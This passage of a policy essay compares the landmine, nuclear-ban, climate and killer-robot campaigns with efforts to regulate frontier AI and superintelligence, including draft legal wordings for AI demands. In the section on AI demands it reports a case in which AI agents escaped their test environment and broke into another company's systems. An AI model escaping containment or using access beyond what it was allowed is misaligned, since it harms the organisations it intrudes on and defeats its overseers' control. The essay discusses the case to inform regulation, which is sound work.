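The timing does not fit Yorke's explanation very well. About 300 MPs had signed the motion by May 2006, but the government still had not acted. In July Miliband was considering personal carbon budgets instead. On 1 September, David Cameron appeared alongside the director of Friends of the Earth to call for a bill. Cameron had become Conservative leader the previous December and was using the environment to improve his party's image. The Liberal Democrats declared their support the same day. Miliband said privately that Labour could not be the only party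 against the idea, and within six weeks he had promised legislation.

Competition between the parties therefore looks like the immediate cause. Friends of the Earth had encouraged it through constituents and by lobbying people close to Cameron, but the group did not make him leader or create his party's need for a new image. Carter and Childs also mention stronger science, heavier media coverage and the Stern report on the economic costs of climate change. They call the campaign "only one factor" in opening the opportunity, but consider its influence profound.

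The campaign's planning also supports this. In 2004 its organisers hoped for a strong bill by 2010, and the speed of events surprised them.

Friends of the Earth groups in seven other European countries then ran versions of the campaign, which give a rough idea of how a similar demand fared in less favourable conditions. Most struggled, because the financial crisis had pushed climate change down the agenda. They also found it harder to put pressure on individual politicians where people vote for party lists. In Hungary more than 400 civil society groups and a parliamentary committee supported a draft bill, but the fossil fuel industry opposed it and the government withdrew it just before the 2010 election.

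Labour would probably have acted on climate change in 2006 anyway, if only to keep up with Cameron. Friends of the Earth most clearly influenced the kind of law that resulted, because it had a short, workable bill ready when ministers suddenly needed one.

### One AI demand written in three ways

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, has used the Climate Change Act as a case study for regulating AI. The comparison is useful, but nobody can add up the danger from a country's AI systems each year the way they can add up its tonnes of carbon dioxide. A campaign for AI safety therefore has to make its demand exact in some other way.

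A coalition could demand, for example, that AI systems not break into other people's computers. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI agents escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The coalition could write its demand as a computing threshold, a banned outcome or a duty to prove safety.

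| | Possible wording | Who could sign | How it ages | What a court would decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing threshold | Nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations without a licence. | AI policy groups, and companies below the line | Badly, unless somebody keeps changing the number | Whether the developer crossed the line, and whether it had a licence |
| Banned outcome | No developer's AI system may enter another organisation's computers without permission. | Almost anyone, including businesses that fear an attack | Well | Whether an intrusion occurred and whose system was responsible |
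| Duty to prove safety | Nobody may run an AI system capable of such intrusions until an independent examiner certifies that it will stay contained. | Unions, churches and consumer groups; few large developers | Well, if the examiners keep up | Whether the developer had a certificate and the examiner had good grounds for it |

The computing threshold is the easiest to apply. A common approximation is that training a model takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a fragment of text) it learns from. Training a model with one trillion parameters would therefore take just under 10²⁶ operations with 16 trillion tokens and just over 10²⁶ with 17 trillion. A developer can do this calculation before training starts, and a court can check it against the company's records. SB 1047, a California bill the governor vetoed in 2024, relied partly on such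 a threshold.

But the number measures computing, while the coalition is worried about intrusions. As developers find more efficient methods, models below the threshold can do things that once required a model above it. A parents' association also has no way of knowing whether 10²⁶ is better than 10²⁵, so it must trust whoever proposed the figure.

*Notes from the other existential risk*, an essay by someone who has spent most of a career on climate change, describes another problem with numerical targets. The target of limiting warming to 1.5°C gave campaigners something to hold governments to, but many people came to see it as a cliff edge, which the science never supported. When 2024 became the first full year above 1.5°C, campaigners had to explain that they had not lost. An AI coalition could face the same problem if it presents a computing threshold as the point where danger begins.

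People can understand the banned outcome without an engineer explaining it. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* takes a similar approach. CoinGeek gives examples of the lines the call's supporters have in mind, such as using AI for mass surveillance and the uncontrolled release of agents that could disrupt critical infrastructure by cyberattack. The disadvantage is that a court can usually act only after the harm. That may be good enough for a break-in, since the threat of a large fine will make the next developer more careful, but it doesn't help with a catastrophe that leaves nobody to sue.

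Drafters can make the law apply earlier by banning a serious risk of the outcome. British MPs tried something like this in March 2026 with an amendment to a cybersecurity bill. As lgonza and the co-author describe it, a minister could order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems when a situation was reasonably likely to cause severe large-scale harm to human life or comparable damage to infrastructure or national security. That definition depends on harm and mentions no technology, so it should still work as technology changes. But it leaves a minister to judge what is reasonably likely, and the developer's lawyers could dispute that judgment.

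The duty to prove safety applies before any harm occurs and puts the burden of proof on the company. A judge would only have to decide whether the examiner had followed the rules and had adequate evidence, not whether the model was safe, much as the High Court did with the Net Zero Strategy. The standard of proof is a problem, as Anthropic's inconclusive biology tests suggest. If no developer can produce the evidence, the duty works as a ban. Some coalition members may want that, but others may not have realized that the duty could have this effect.

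These versions would have treated the Hugging Face intrusion differently. A developer with a licence would not have violated the computing threshold. The banned outcome would plainly cover the intrusion, though the developer might argue, as the climate essay says some people did at the time, that it happened in a test with the safeguards deliberately switched off. That argument would fail under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Under the duty to prove safety, running the agents without a certificate would have been an offence even if they had never left the test.

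A legislature could combine the approaches, using a computing threshold to determine which developers need a certificate and a duty to define what they must prove. Coalition members would then have to agree only on the duty, and a regulator could update the threshold without asking them all to sign again.

### Three calls for a halt

The campaigns for a moratorium on advanced AI have dealt with the trade-off in different ways. In its open letter of March 2023, the Future of Life Institute (2023) called on all AI labs to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's leading model, for at least six months. The date and the length were exact, but the letter did not define "powerful", so a developer could have argued that its next model was merely cheaper or better at writing code. Signatories wanted the labs to use the pause to develop shared safety protocols but did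 not make this a condition for ending it, so a lab could have resumed training after six months without changing anything.

The letter was addressed to the companies, with governments only as a fallback, and the companies did not pause. Fortune (2023) reported that the computer scientist Andrew Ng called the proposal "a terrible idea". The comparison with GPT-4 also soon became outdated. By September 2026 OpenAI was releasing GPT-6 Astra, and a law based on the letter's wording would by then have covered many models that nobody was worried about.

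The institute dropped both the deadline and the product name in its October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence. The statement's one-sentence demand is for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". The signatories were unusually diverse politically. CyberScoop lists Steve Bannon, Susan Rice and Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Fortune (2025) adds will.i.am and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex. The Future of Life Institute has since counted 134,015 signatures.

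The signatories probably did not all mean the same thing. Stuart Russell, a leading AI researcher who supports the statement, told reporters that it was not "a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a "proposal to require adequate safety measures", according to The Decoder. He has a point, because a prohibition that ends when scientists agree on safety is a duty to prove safety to a very high standard. But someone who signed because the text says "prohibition" might not have understood it that way.

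A legislator would have to fill large gaps in the sentence. It does not specify which body decides when scientists have reached a consensus, or whether public buy-in means a referendum, a vote in Congress or a favorable opinion poll. It is also unclear which public counts, since a system built in California would affect people in Kenya. The institute may not have minded. People Matters reported that Anthony Aguirre described the aim as "social permission for people to talk about it". The vagueness helped with that aim, and it is a problem only if campaigners expect a legislature to turn the same sentence into a bill.

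The call for a moratorium on frontier AI of 29 September 2026 is much closer to a legislative programme. More than 60 organisations and experts supported it, according to the Business and Human Rights Centre's *60+ civil society organisations and experts call for a global moratorium*. The text appears in Media Rights Agenda's *MRA Joins IFEX Members, Experts in Call for Global Moratorium* (2026). Its signatories make separate demands of governments, companies and investors, and ask governments to begin negotiating a binding international agreement. The moratorium would last until five conditions were met:

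- independent assessment and certification of models before release, including effective means of containment and shutdown
- disclosure of spending on safety, serious incidents and failed tests
- human rights and environmental due diligence, with civil and criminal liability for companies and executives
- a ban on capabilities that nobody can reliably control, such as runaway self-improvement
- strict controls on AI in critical sectors, including health and finance.

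Most of these conditions are laws, so parliaments could end the moratorium by passing them. It is easier to verify that a law has passed than that scientists have reached a consensus. Several of the conditions are also technically neutral.

The definitions are weaker. The signatories define frontier AI as "advanced or autonomous" models with the potential to cause severe or widespread harm. Because of the "or", this could include a fairly simple autonomous drone. It is also unclear whether a cheap model that helps criminals commit mass fraud would count as advanced. The demands don't quite match either. Companies must stop development, deployment and sale, but the demand to governments covers development, financing and sale, not deployment. Someone drafting the rules would need to know whether hospitals and offices had to switch off the models they already use.

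The text reflects the interests of its signatories, who work on digital rights, labour, racial and gender justice, the environment and other causes. Its conditions include something for most of them. Bannon signed the Statement on Superintelligence, but it is hard to imagine him signing a demand for environmental due diligence. The extra detail probably made the call more useful to legislators but less attractive to conservatives.

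### Whether a law can define superintelligence

Opponents of a ban can object that no law could define what it prohibits. A company must be able to tell in advance whether a project is illegal, especially if its executives could go to prison. Yet "outperforms humans at essentially all cognitive tasks" describes a finished system. Nobody has an agreed list of cognitive tasks, and a system that excelled at everything except a few visual puzzles might escape the ban. By the time a test proved a model superintelligent, the developer would already have broken the law and the ban would have failed.

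Companies' own definitions do little to help a coalition agree on one demand. According to Axios, OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as AI that can outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A system that met this definition could replace most office workers and still fall short of superintelligence as campaigners define it.

One reply, suggested by Russell's reading of the statement, is that the law need not define superintelligence. It could require every developer above some level of capability or computing to prove that its system is safe. A system too dangerous to certify would then never get permission, whether or not it counted as superintelligence.

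Supporters of a ban can also propose restricting the precursors to superintelligence, which inspectors can look for before the finished system exists. The moratorium call would prohibit recursive self-improvement that could outpace containment, and ControlAI, a group that lobbies legislators, wants policies aimed at technologies that lead to superintelligence. But precursors also have legitimate uses, and a company that uses AI to write its own software could reasonably ask how much self-improvement the ban would allow.

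Legislatures often pass laws with imprecise terms and leave regulators and courts to settle them. Governments seem to expect the same for AI. The Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* reports that in September 2026, 22 political leaders called for an international institution that would bring states together when AI systems crossed defined capability thresholds, but left the thresholds for later negotiation. This postpones the hardest decision to a stage where companies will have more experts than the coalition does.

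A law could also prohibit attempts to build superintelligence. Musk has described the rise of digital superintelligence as "happening in real time", and a company that tells investors it is building superintelligence can hardly claim not to know what the word means. The weakness of this approach is that companies would stop using the word.

The replies make a workable ban seem possible, though not one that copies the definition in the campaign's text. Drafters would need a threshold, a list of precursors or a standard of proof, and the signatories of the Statement on Superintelligence have not agreed on any of these. Friends of the Earth had its two-page bill before it had a coalition, so its allies knew roughly what law they were supporting. Most supporters of a ban on superintelligence have signed before seeing a bill, and some may leave when they see one.

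## How the landmine campaign was run and how it won a treaty

The International Campaign to Ban Landmines decided what to demand when it was founded in 1992, and it won a treaty five years later. Antipersonnel landmines are small explosives that go off when somebody steps on or touches them, sometimes decades after the war in which they were laid. The campaign wanted governments to stop using, making, stockpiling and trading them, and the Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 forbids all four. More than a thousand organisations took part, though the campaign had no head office and, for most of the time, little money. The organisations' worst quarrels came after governments had agreed the treaty's text.

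### Six founders and no head office

Most of the founders came across landmines through other work. Handicap International, for example, fitted artificial limbs. "We got tired of putting legs on people," its US director, Susan Walker, recalled in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *A Campaign to Sweep Away Danger* (1997). Medico International, a German health charity, and the Vietnam Veterans of America Foundation started the campaign in 1991. In October 1992 they formally launched it with Handicap International, Human Rights Watch, Physicians for Human Rights and the UK-based Mines Advisory Group.

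Mines hindered each member's own work, so members did not have to share a view of war or disarmament. Farmers would not work mined fields, which held back development projects, and refugees would not resettle near them. Health workers in rural Cambodia stayed off mined roads, and Walker said that polio was reappearing because they could not vaccinate people. One ban would help all these groups, whereas the Pro-Human AI Declaration needed 33 principles to offer something to each constituency.

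The campaign also asked for more money to clear mines and help victims, according to a short history on the Nobel Prize website, *International Campaign to Ban Landmines*. These requests gave aid groups another reason to join and did not complicate the ban. By late 1997 the members ranged from Greenpeace and Caritas to the Mozambican Association of Women Lawyers and the Cambridge Zen Center in Massachusetts.

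In 1993 the six founders formally became the steering committee and recognised Jody Williams, whom the veterans' foundation had hired, as coordinator. The committee added the Afghan and Cambodian campaigns and the Swedish branch of Save the Children in 1996, then the South African and Kenyan campaigns early in 1997. Groups from countries with mines in the ground therefore had seats on the committee before the final negotiations began.

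The committee left each organisation and national campaign to do what suited its own country, and members met regularly to agree on strategy and joint actions. Williams (1999), in *The International Campaign to Ban Landmines*, calls this loose structure a core strength and says that the founders deliberately set up no secretariat. In France, Handicap International collected 320,000 petition signatures. American campaigners drove a "Ban Bus" from California to Ottawa, and monks marched through Phnom Penh.

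Williams argues that without a central office, nobody could expect somebody else to do the work, which partly addresses the problem of free riding. The meetings also helped, because each plan of action specified who was responsible for each task, as Human Rights Watch (2011) recalled in a speech to the treaty's members. But the campaign had more than a thousand members, and many probably contributed little beyond their names.

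Williams describes no voting rule and no formal test for joining other than sharing the goal. The campaign hardly needed either for several years, because members could stay out of joint actions they disliked, and the demand itself kept out organisations that wanted an exception for their own country's army.

Rutherford (1999) argues in *The Landmine Ban and NGOs*, a workshop draft, that central coordination distinguished the campaign from other international movements, which tend to fragment. Members were free to act as they liked, but they relied on Williams for much of their information. She updated them by telephone and fax and, from about 1996, by email, so a campaigner in one capital could tell officials what other governments were doing. The campaign often heard of developments before the governments did.

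That person's salary, about $61,000 a year, came from the veterans' foundation, the campaign's largest financial backer, so the other members depended on a coordinator whom one member employed. The foundation's president, Bobby Muller, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that its mine-related work, including the international and US campaigns, might cost nearly $3 million in 1997, after several lean years. The Ploughshares Fund had given about $500,000 to groups in the campaign since it began. George Soros's Open Society Institute promised $1.5 million a year for three years to match other donations. Most of the large sums therefore came late in the campaign.

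### The quarrel over the Nobel Prize

On 10 October 1997 the Norwegian Nobel Committee announced that it would award the peace prize jointly to the campaign and to Williams, with the $1 million split equally between them. Within months the coalition was in serious trouble, as the Los Angeles Times article *Nobel Prize Sets Off a Land Mine* described in early 1998.

Many campaigners thought at least half a dozen people had been crucial and that the Nobel Committee should not have singled out Williams. She had not decided what to do with her share, which annoyed members who had assumed she would give it to the campaign. The campaign's $500,000 was a bigger problem, because the members could not agree on who should hold it. Some of the steering committee, which by then had twelve members, rejected at least two offers to put it in trust. The Nobel Committee kept the money in Oslo while the campaign's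 members argued.

Muller summed up the change: "There were never any fights over money before because we didn't have any."

Muller and Williams also disagreed about strategy. Muller, a former Marine lieutenant, thought the treaty would be worth little without the United States and had spent years courting the Pentagon. Williams thought an American signature would be nice but not vital. After winning the prize, she called President Clinton a "weenie" for siding with his generals, and Muller believed the remark had badly damaged his work. The two could pursue different approaches without much harm while the campaign was obscure, but her approach affected everyone else's once reporters began to treat her as the campaign's voice.

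The Los Angeles Times reported that Williams had severed ties with the foundation, but Karacs (1998) wrote in *Dispute freezes Nobel landmine cash* that the foundation had abruptly dismissed her. A conference in Frankfurt that February tried to calm the dispute by having her hand over the campaign's daily running to a staff member. Meanwhile, Muller was planning to move his foundation's resources to domestic lobbying.

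The campaign survived partly because governments had finished negotiating the treaty in September, so the dispute could disrupt only the signing and ratification. Muller said that even getting through those weeks without a public break-up had been hard. If the prize had come a year earlier, the members might have been fighting over a bank account while diplomats drafted the text.

A loose structure that works well for organising a march is poorly suited to deciding who owns half a million dollars. An AI coalition that copies the landmine campaign's informality could agree in advance who holds its money and who speaks for it. The landmine campaign later became more formal. Human Rights Watch describes a general meeting every two years, with about 160 participants in March 2001, and permanent working groups on subjects such as the treaty and help for victims. A board shared with the Cluster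 Munition Coalition now oversees strategy, finances and staff, according to ICBL's *Governance Board*.

### The Ottawa process

Governments already had a forum for negotiating rules on landmines. The 1980 UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons placed mild restrictions on their use, and a conference to review it opened in Vienna in September 1995 and ended in Geneva on 3 May 1996. The conference worked by consensus, so any government could block a change. Delegates discussed how easy mines should be to detect and how long unmarked ones could stay active. They tightened the rules, but a ban never got on to the agenda and mines remained legal.

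Some countries had gone further on their own. In 1992 the US Congress passed a one-year moratorium on exporting mines, which Senator Patrick Leahy had written and Congress later renewed. Muller thought the moratorium had inspired a serious international campaign, because a superpower seemed willing to give up one of its weapons. In March 1995 Belgium became the first country to ban mines completely.

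In the spring of 1996 the campaign asked governments that claimed to favour a ban to meet as a group in Geneva. Williams recalls that the first meetings were tentative and some campaigners feared the governments would take over the process to weaken it. At the third meeting, as the review conference closed, Canada offered to host the group in October.

Governments met in Ottawa in October to produce a plan, and signed a declaration in favour of a ban. Lloyd Axworthy, Canada's foreign minister, then challenged them to negotiate a treaty within a year. According to Williams, even the governments keenest on a ban were "horrified", because he had ignored normal diplomatic procedure. But they had just publicly backed a ban, so they could not easily refuse to write the treaty. Axworthy's challenge began what became known as the Ottawa process.

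Austria wrote the draft treaty, and supporters met in Brussels in June 1997. According to the Arms Control Association's *Closing In On a Landmine Ban*, Williams said there that the campaign wanted a treaty without "exceptions, reservations or loopholes" and would oppose concessions to any government. Many governments and campaigners would rather the United States stayed away from the final talks than came to change the draft substantially.

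Formal negotiations took three weeks in Oslo that September. The United States wanted to keep the option of using mines in Korea, where it had 37,000 troops. Human Rights Watch feared that other delegations would weaken the text through a series of small amendments. Three arrangements helped to prevent this:

- The talks did not require consensus, so Washington could argue for an exception but could not veto a text without one.
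- Campaigners were in the negotiations and could see which delegations were wavering.
- They passed the news to national campaigns. Rutherford reports that when they heard the Australian delegation was backing a large loophole, Australians lobbied their government in Canberra.

Eighty-nine countries adopted the treaty. Williams and Human Rights Watch say the adopted text was stronger than the draft, though both had helped win the treaty.

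In December 1997, 122 countries signed the treaty in Ottawa. Most campaigners had hoped only to keep the original 89, so Human Rights Watch gives the Nobel Prize much of the credit for the increase. At the time, Williams credited the prize with only about 20 more countries, including Japan. Some of the added countries would probably have signed anyway, since attending a ceremony is easier than negotiating for three weeks. The United States, Russia and China did not sign. The treaty became binding international law on 1 March 1999, after 40 countries had ratified it.

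Refusing exceptions may have lost the campaign the American signature, but it also avoided a round of bargaining in which every government with a difficult border could have asked for the same exceptions as the United States. The Oslo negotiators judged that a complete ban would be better than a weaker one with more powerful members. Muller never fully agreed with that choice.

### Why it succeeded

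Participants and scholars offer at least four explanations for the campaign's success: humanitarian framing, survivors' testimony, advocacy by mid-sized states, and the limited military value of mines. All four were present at once, so this case alone cannot show how much each mattered. The explanations have very different implications for AI, which leading states value highly.

Rutherford (2000), in *The Evolving Arms Control Agenda*, emphasises how campaigners framed the issue. They first got governments and the public to notice mines, whose legality had been an obscure subject until the early 1990s, and then shifted the debate from mines' military usefulness to the harm they did to civilians. In his view, theories based on states' strategic interests can explain who signed, but not how a ban came to be considered. E-International Relations' *A Bloodless War* adds that campaigners linked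 mines to rules people already accepted, above all that armies should not target civilians. Defenders of mines also could not argue that people, rather than weapons, do the killing, because nobody pulls a trigger to set off a mine.

This approach should work for a prized technology when a particular use of it plainly breaks an accepted rule, such as an AI system encouraging a child to self-harm. Training a more capable model breaks no such rule, and governments hope the same model will speed up medical progress or strengthen their armed forces. Campaigners would probably do better to attach an existing taboo to one dangerous capability than to try to persuade people that the whole technology is shameful.

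Mine victims were the campaign's most persuasive advocates, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy. Kathryn Wolford of Lutheran World Relief said that people in mined countries had also pushed American charities to aim for more than caring for the injured. Survivors could show the harm mines did without an exact count of buried mines, which campaigners did not have. Muller spoke of 100 million and other campaigners of 110 million, but the US State Department later estimated 59 to 69 million.

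It is debatable how far the coalition spoke for such people. Beier, a scholar at McMaster University, doubts the popular idea that it expressed the will of global civil society and draws attention to the views of people from heavily mined areas.

A campaign to prevent a future catastrophe has no survivors who can testify about it. Parents of children harmed by chatbots, or victims of a cyberattack by AI agents, can describe real injuries, but their stories cannot show that a much more capable system would escape human control. If the landmine campaign depended mainly on testimony, that is another reason to expect rules on present harms before rules on superintelligence.

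Another explanation gives more credit to governments. Williams herself says that without committed governments the treaty would have remained a "utopian dream". Canada set the deadline, Austria wrote the draft and Norway hosted the final talks. Anderson (2000), in *The Ottawa Convention Banning Landmines*, sharply questions the claim that campaigners democratised international law by making a treaty from below. On either view, the campaign created the political pressure and needed governments willing to negotiate outside the usual forum.

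Mid-sized states could do a great deal about landmines because each country's ban helps on its own. If Canada destroys its mines, there are fewer in the world even if Russia keeps its own. A country with no frontier AI developer has less to give up, and its ban would not stop an American or Chinese company from training a dangerous model. The problem is worse for superintelligence, since a single developer outside the treaty might be enough to cause a disaster. Mid-sized states could still draft a treaty and make a standard respectable, but a treaty without the countries where the leading developers work would leave out most of the danger. The campaigns against nuclear and autonomous weapons have run into a similar difficulty.

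The last explanation is that governments gave up mines because they did not value them very much. In his article, Rutherford treats doubtful military usefulness as one of the conditions under which campaigners can win a ban, but in his earlier workshop paper he stressed that mines still had military uses. The disagreement is partly about degree. In *The Ottawa Process*, an activist's summary, Faure-Brac describes mines as neither militarily vital nor economically important, but also notes that armies had built them into their war plans and considered them as ordinary as bullets. The Pentagon found mines useful enough to refuse to give them up in Korea, but most other governments did not think they were worth defending against a large public campaign.

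This is the most discouraging explanation for AI campaigners. Leading states regard frontier AI as a source of wealth and military power, so they have more reason to resist limits on it than they had to resist a mine ban. But no government has much use for an AI system it cannot control. A state would give up less by requiring developers to prove they can contain a system before running it than by banning powerful AI, and it may even want the result.

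### Monitoring by campaigners

The treaty created no inspection body, so the campaign set up its own monitoring. Every year since 1999, its researchers have published Landmine Monitor, which compares what governments report with what actually happens. Monitoring gives a coalition useful work after it has won, when members would otherwise drift away.

By November 2026 the treaty had 162 members, 157 of which reported holding no stockpile, according to Human Rights Watch's *Landmines* (2026). Ninety-four countries have finished destroying their stocks, which totaled more than 55 million mines. Thirty-two have cleared all their known minefields, most recently Croatia.

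Casualty figures are harder to interpret. In 2025 mines and other explosives left over from war killed or injured at least 6,929 people, the most since 2020. About half of them were in Myanmar and Syria, neither of which has joined the treaty. Syria's total rose by more than 50 percent as people returned after the fall of the Assad government, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026). In 1997 campaigners estimated the annual toll from mines at about 25,000. The 2025 figure includes only cases that Landmine Monitor could record, so comparing the two suggests a large fall but can't show its size.

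Landmine Monitor reports violations by treaty members, even though the campaigners who run it have a reason to make the treaty look successful. The violators include Greece and Ukraine, which still hold stockpiles they should have destroyed. Its reports can embarrass these governments but not punish them. An AI coalition would find monitoring harder. Local people can often tell a researcher where a minefield is, but outsiders cannot see an unreleased model in a company's data centre. The coalition would need a law giving auditors access before it could monitor much.

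### Five countries leave

Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania completed their withdrawal from the Mine Ban Treaty in December 2025, and Finland and Poland followed in early 2026. No country had left before. Arms Control Association's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* describes the departures as the largest number of exits from any humanitarian disarmament treaty.

All five countries cited the threat from Russia, which has never joined the treaty and has used mines extensively in Ukraine. Poland's deputy defence minister, Paweł Zalewski, said his country had to defend itself against a neighbour with "very aggressive intentions", according to Arab News' *Poland withdraws from treaty banning antipersonnel mines*. Poland intends to buy almost 15 million mines from domestic manufacturers, according to The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026). That is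 more than a quarter of the total number the treaty's members have destroyed. Polish officials have also raised the possibility of selling mines to allies, and Finland plans to start making one million in 2028.

The five left legally, since the treaty lets a member withdraw with six months' notice. But a member that is in an armed conflict when the notice runs out remains bound until the fighting ends, so Ukraine could not leave this way. In July 2025 it announced that it would "suspend the operation" of the treaty during its war with Russia, and it has since made and used mines, including some dropped by drones. Human Rights Watch considers the suspension unlawful and Ukraine still fully bound. The legal reasoning, given in UN Geneva's *UNIDIR Press conference* (2025), is that the treaty forbids use "under any circumstances" and permits no reservations.

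These events fit the explanation based on military value better than the others. The harm mines do to civilians had not changed, but governments near Russia had come to think they needed the weapon. The stigma still has some effect, since only five of 166 members left and Lebanon joined in the middle of a conflict. However, most of the countries that stayed in the treaty were not among those that felt most threatened.

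Leaving the treaty was still harder than it had been for Anthropic to drop its pause commitment. The five governments had to give formal notice, wait six months and defend the decision in public, and a government at war could not lawfully leave. These obstacles delayed the withdrawals but did not prevent them. Much like Anthropic, Poland left because the rule restricted it but not a rival that had never accepted it.

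## Seeking treaties when leading states resist

The leading military powers value nuclear weapons and military AI far more than most governments valued landmines, and any of them can refuse to sign a ban. A coalition that wants a treaty can keep negotiating in a forum that includes those powers, or support a separate treaty without them. The campaign against nuclear weapons went ahead without the nuclear-armed states, and none of them has joined the treaty it won in 2017. Stop Killer Robots has mostly worked in a forum that includes the leading military powers. In November 2026, after more than a decade of talks, governments there agreed to continue for two more years.

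### Where to negotiate

The usual forum for rules on particular weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose review conference failed to ban mines in 1996. Its 128 members, including the United States, Russia and China, decide by consensus. Any one of them can therefore block an agreement (ABC News, *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*, 2026). Campaigners put up with this because the leading states are more likely to follow a rule they helped to write.

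A government can also hold up the convention's work without opposing any proposal. Reaching Critical Will (2025), a disarmament group that reports on the meetings, says some states prevented debate by refusing to confirm the rules of procedure. It also says members seemed to have trouble finding anyone willing to chair the 2026 review conference.

In a separate process, such as the Ottawa process on landmines, the host government decides whom to invite and how the meeting will make decisions. Campaigners can also seek a treaty through the UN General Assembly, where every member has a vote and a majority can call a treaty conference over the objections of the great powers. In either case, the treaty binds only the countries that join it.

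Requiring consensus sometimes helps campaigners too. In 2008 more than a hundred governments agreed on a treaty outside the convention against cluster munitions, which scatter small bombs over a wide area. The United States then backed weaker rules inside the convention, but these failed in 2011 when about fifty states objected.

### The nuclear ban treaty

The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons, launched in Australia in 2007, modelled itself on the landmine campaign. By 2017 it had more than 450 partner organisations, including doctors' associations, churches and peace groups, in about 100 countries. The nuclear powers that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty had promised to pursue disarmament, but the treaty sets no deadline. The campaign stopped waiting for them and asked other governments to ban the weapons first.

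Norway, Mexico and Austria hosted conferences in 2013 and 2014 on what a nuclear explosion would do to people and how little relief workers could help afterwards. Countries without nuclear weapons could speak about this with as much authority as countries that had them. In December 2016 the UN General Assembly voted to hold a conference the following year to negotiate a treaty. The conference could decide by majority, and the nuclear-armed states stayed away.

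On 7 July 2017, 122 countries voted for the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. The Netherlands voted against and Singapore abstained. Members may not develop, test, make, possess, use or threaten to use nuclear weapons, or let another country station them on their territory. The treaty took effect in January 2021, and more than 70 countries have joined.

On the day of the vote to adopt the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, Britain, France and the United States said they did not intend "to sign, ratify or ever become party to it". The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimates that China had about 270 warheads in 2017 and at least 600 by 2025. The treaty did not cause or prevent that increase.

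Supporters of such treaties hope to influence the countries outside them indirectly, starting with investors. ABP, a large Dutch pension fund, said in January 2018 that it would sell its shares in companies that make nuclear weapons, though it may have had other reasons. Cluster munitions are a clearer example. The United States never joined the treaty banning them, but Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped production in 2016 and cited the difficulty of getting approval for foreign sales.

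Allies can also make a banned weapon less convenient for countries that keep it. After Britain joined the cluster munitions treaty, the United States moved its stocks off British territory. America's allies have been much more cautious about banning nuclear weapons. The Dutch government took part in the 2017 negotiations under pressure from its parliament, then cast the only vote against the treaty. Germany sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022 but stayed away from the third in 2025.

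The effect of stigma is the hardest to measure. Governments may be more reluctant to use or threaten to use a weapon that most countries have condemned, but they often do so anyway in a war. Russia has made repeated nuclear threats since it invaded Ukraine in 2022, and the United States sent Ukraine cluster munitions in 2023. Stigma also affects countries unevenly, because campaigners can lobby freely in London but not in Moscow or Beijing.

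A treaty on frontier AI without the United States and China would have the same limits as the nuclear ban, but its members might have more leverage because AI companies depend on foreign suppliers and customers. For example, the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. A treaty could forbid members to supply developers who had not proved their systems safe. But the Netherlands would lose a lot of business and might face American retaliation.

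Countries could apply milder pressure through access to their customers. At a meeting in New York in September 2026, according to El Cronista's *UN*, speakers argued that companies will adopt the strictest standard everywhere because frontier models cost too much to train a separate version for each jurisdiction. That may be true of a model a company wants to sell worldwide, but the company can also delay its release in strict countries. Restricting access to customers also wouldn't affect a model that the company uses only in its own laboratory.

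### Stop Killer Robots

The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, now usually called Stop Killer Robots, is the longest-running broad coalition on an AI issue. Its more than 250 member organisations, in about 70 countries, work on human rights, peace, religion, development and technology. Several of its founders, including Human Rights Watch and Mines Action Canada, had worked on landmines, as had Jody Williams.

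The coalition wants a treaty that prohibits autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and restricts the rest. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains that someone who switches on an autonomous weapon may not know what it will hit, or when and where. The degree of control varies widely. An officer who sends a drone to look for radar stations in one empty valley for half an hour has a fair idea of what it might attack. If the drone could search a whole province for a week and attack anyone it classified as a soldier, the officer would have very little idea of whom it might attack, or when and where.

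Meaningful human control is a technically neutral aim, because it applies whether or not a weapon uses AI and leaves engineers to work out how to keep a person in control. Coalition members with very different views of the military can support it. But armies can claim that they already meet it, on the grounds that an officer always decides to switch the weapon on. A treaty would have to define "meaningful" more exactly, for example by limiting how long a weapon may operate and over what area.

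Governments first discussed autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons in 2014, and a formal group of experts began work in 2017. The convention's 2021 review conference did not agree to negotiate new law. In a press release, the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots accused a minority of states, including the United States and Russia, of using the consensus rule to hold the majority "hostage".

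In October 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross asked governments to conclude a treaty by 2026. The convention's members responded by giving the experts a new mandate lasting until the next review conference, in 2026. In *2023 CCW falls short of the UN Secretary-General and ICRC calls* (2023), Stop Killer Robots criticized the mandate for not including treaty negotiations. The mandate, reproduced by the United Nations (2025), also required the group to adopt its report by consensus and gave it ten days of meetings a year.

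### What the General Assembly votes show

Supporters also took the issue to the General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, has voted on autonomous weapons every year since 2023.

| Year | Votes in favour in the First Committee |
|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 |
| 2024 | 161 |
| 2025 | 156 |
| 2026 | 163 |

The resolutions have become more demanding while support has hardly changed, which is a good sign for the coalition. The 2023 resolution mainly asked the Secretary-General to collect governments' views. The Red Cross describes the 2026 resolution as a call to negotiate an instrument, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The United States, however, supported the first two resolutions and opposed the third.

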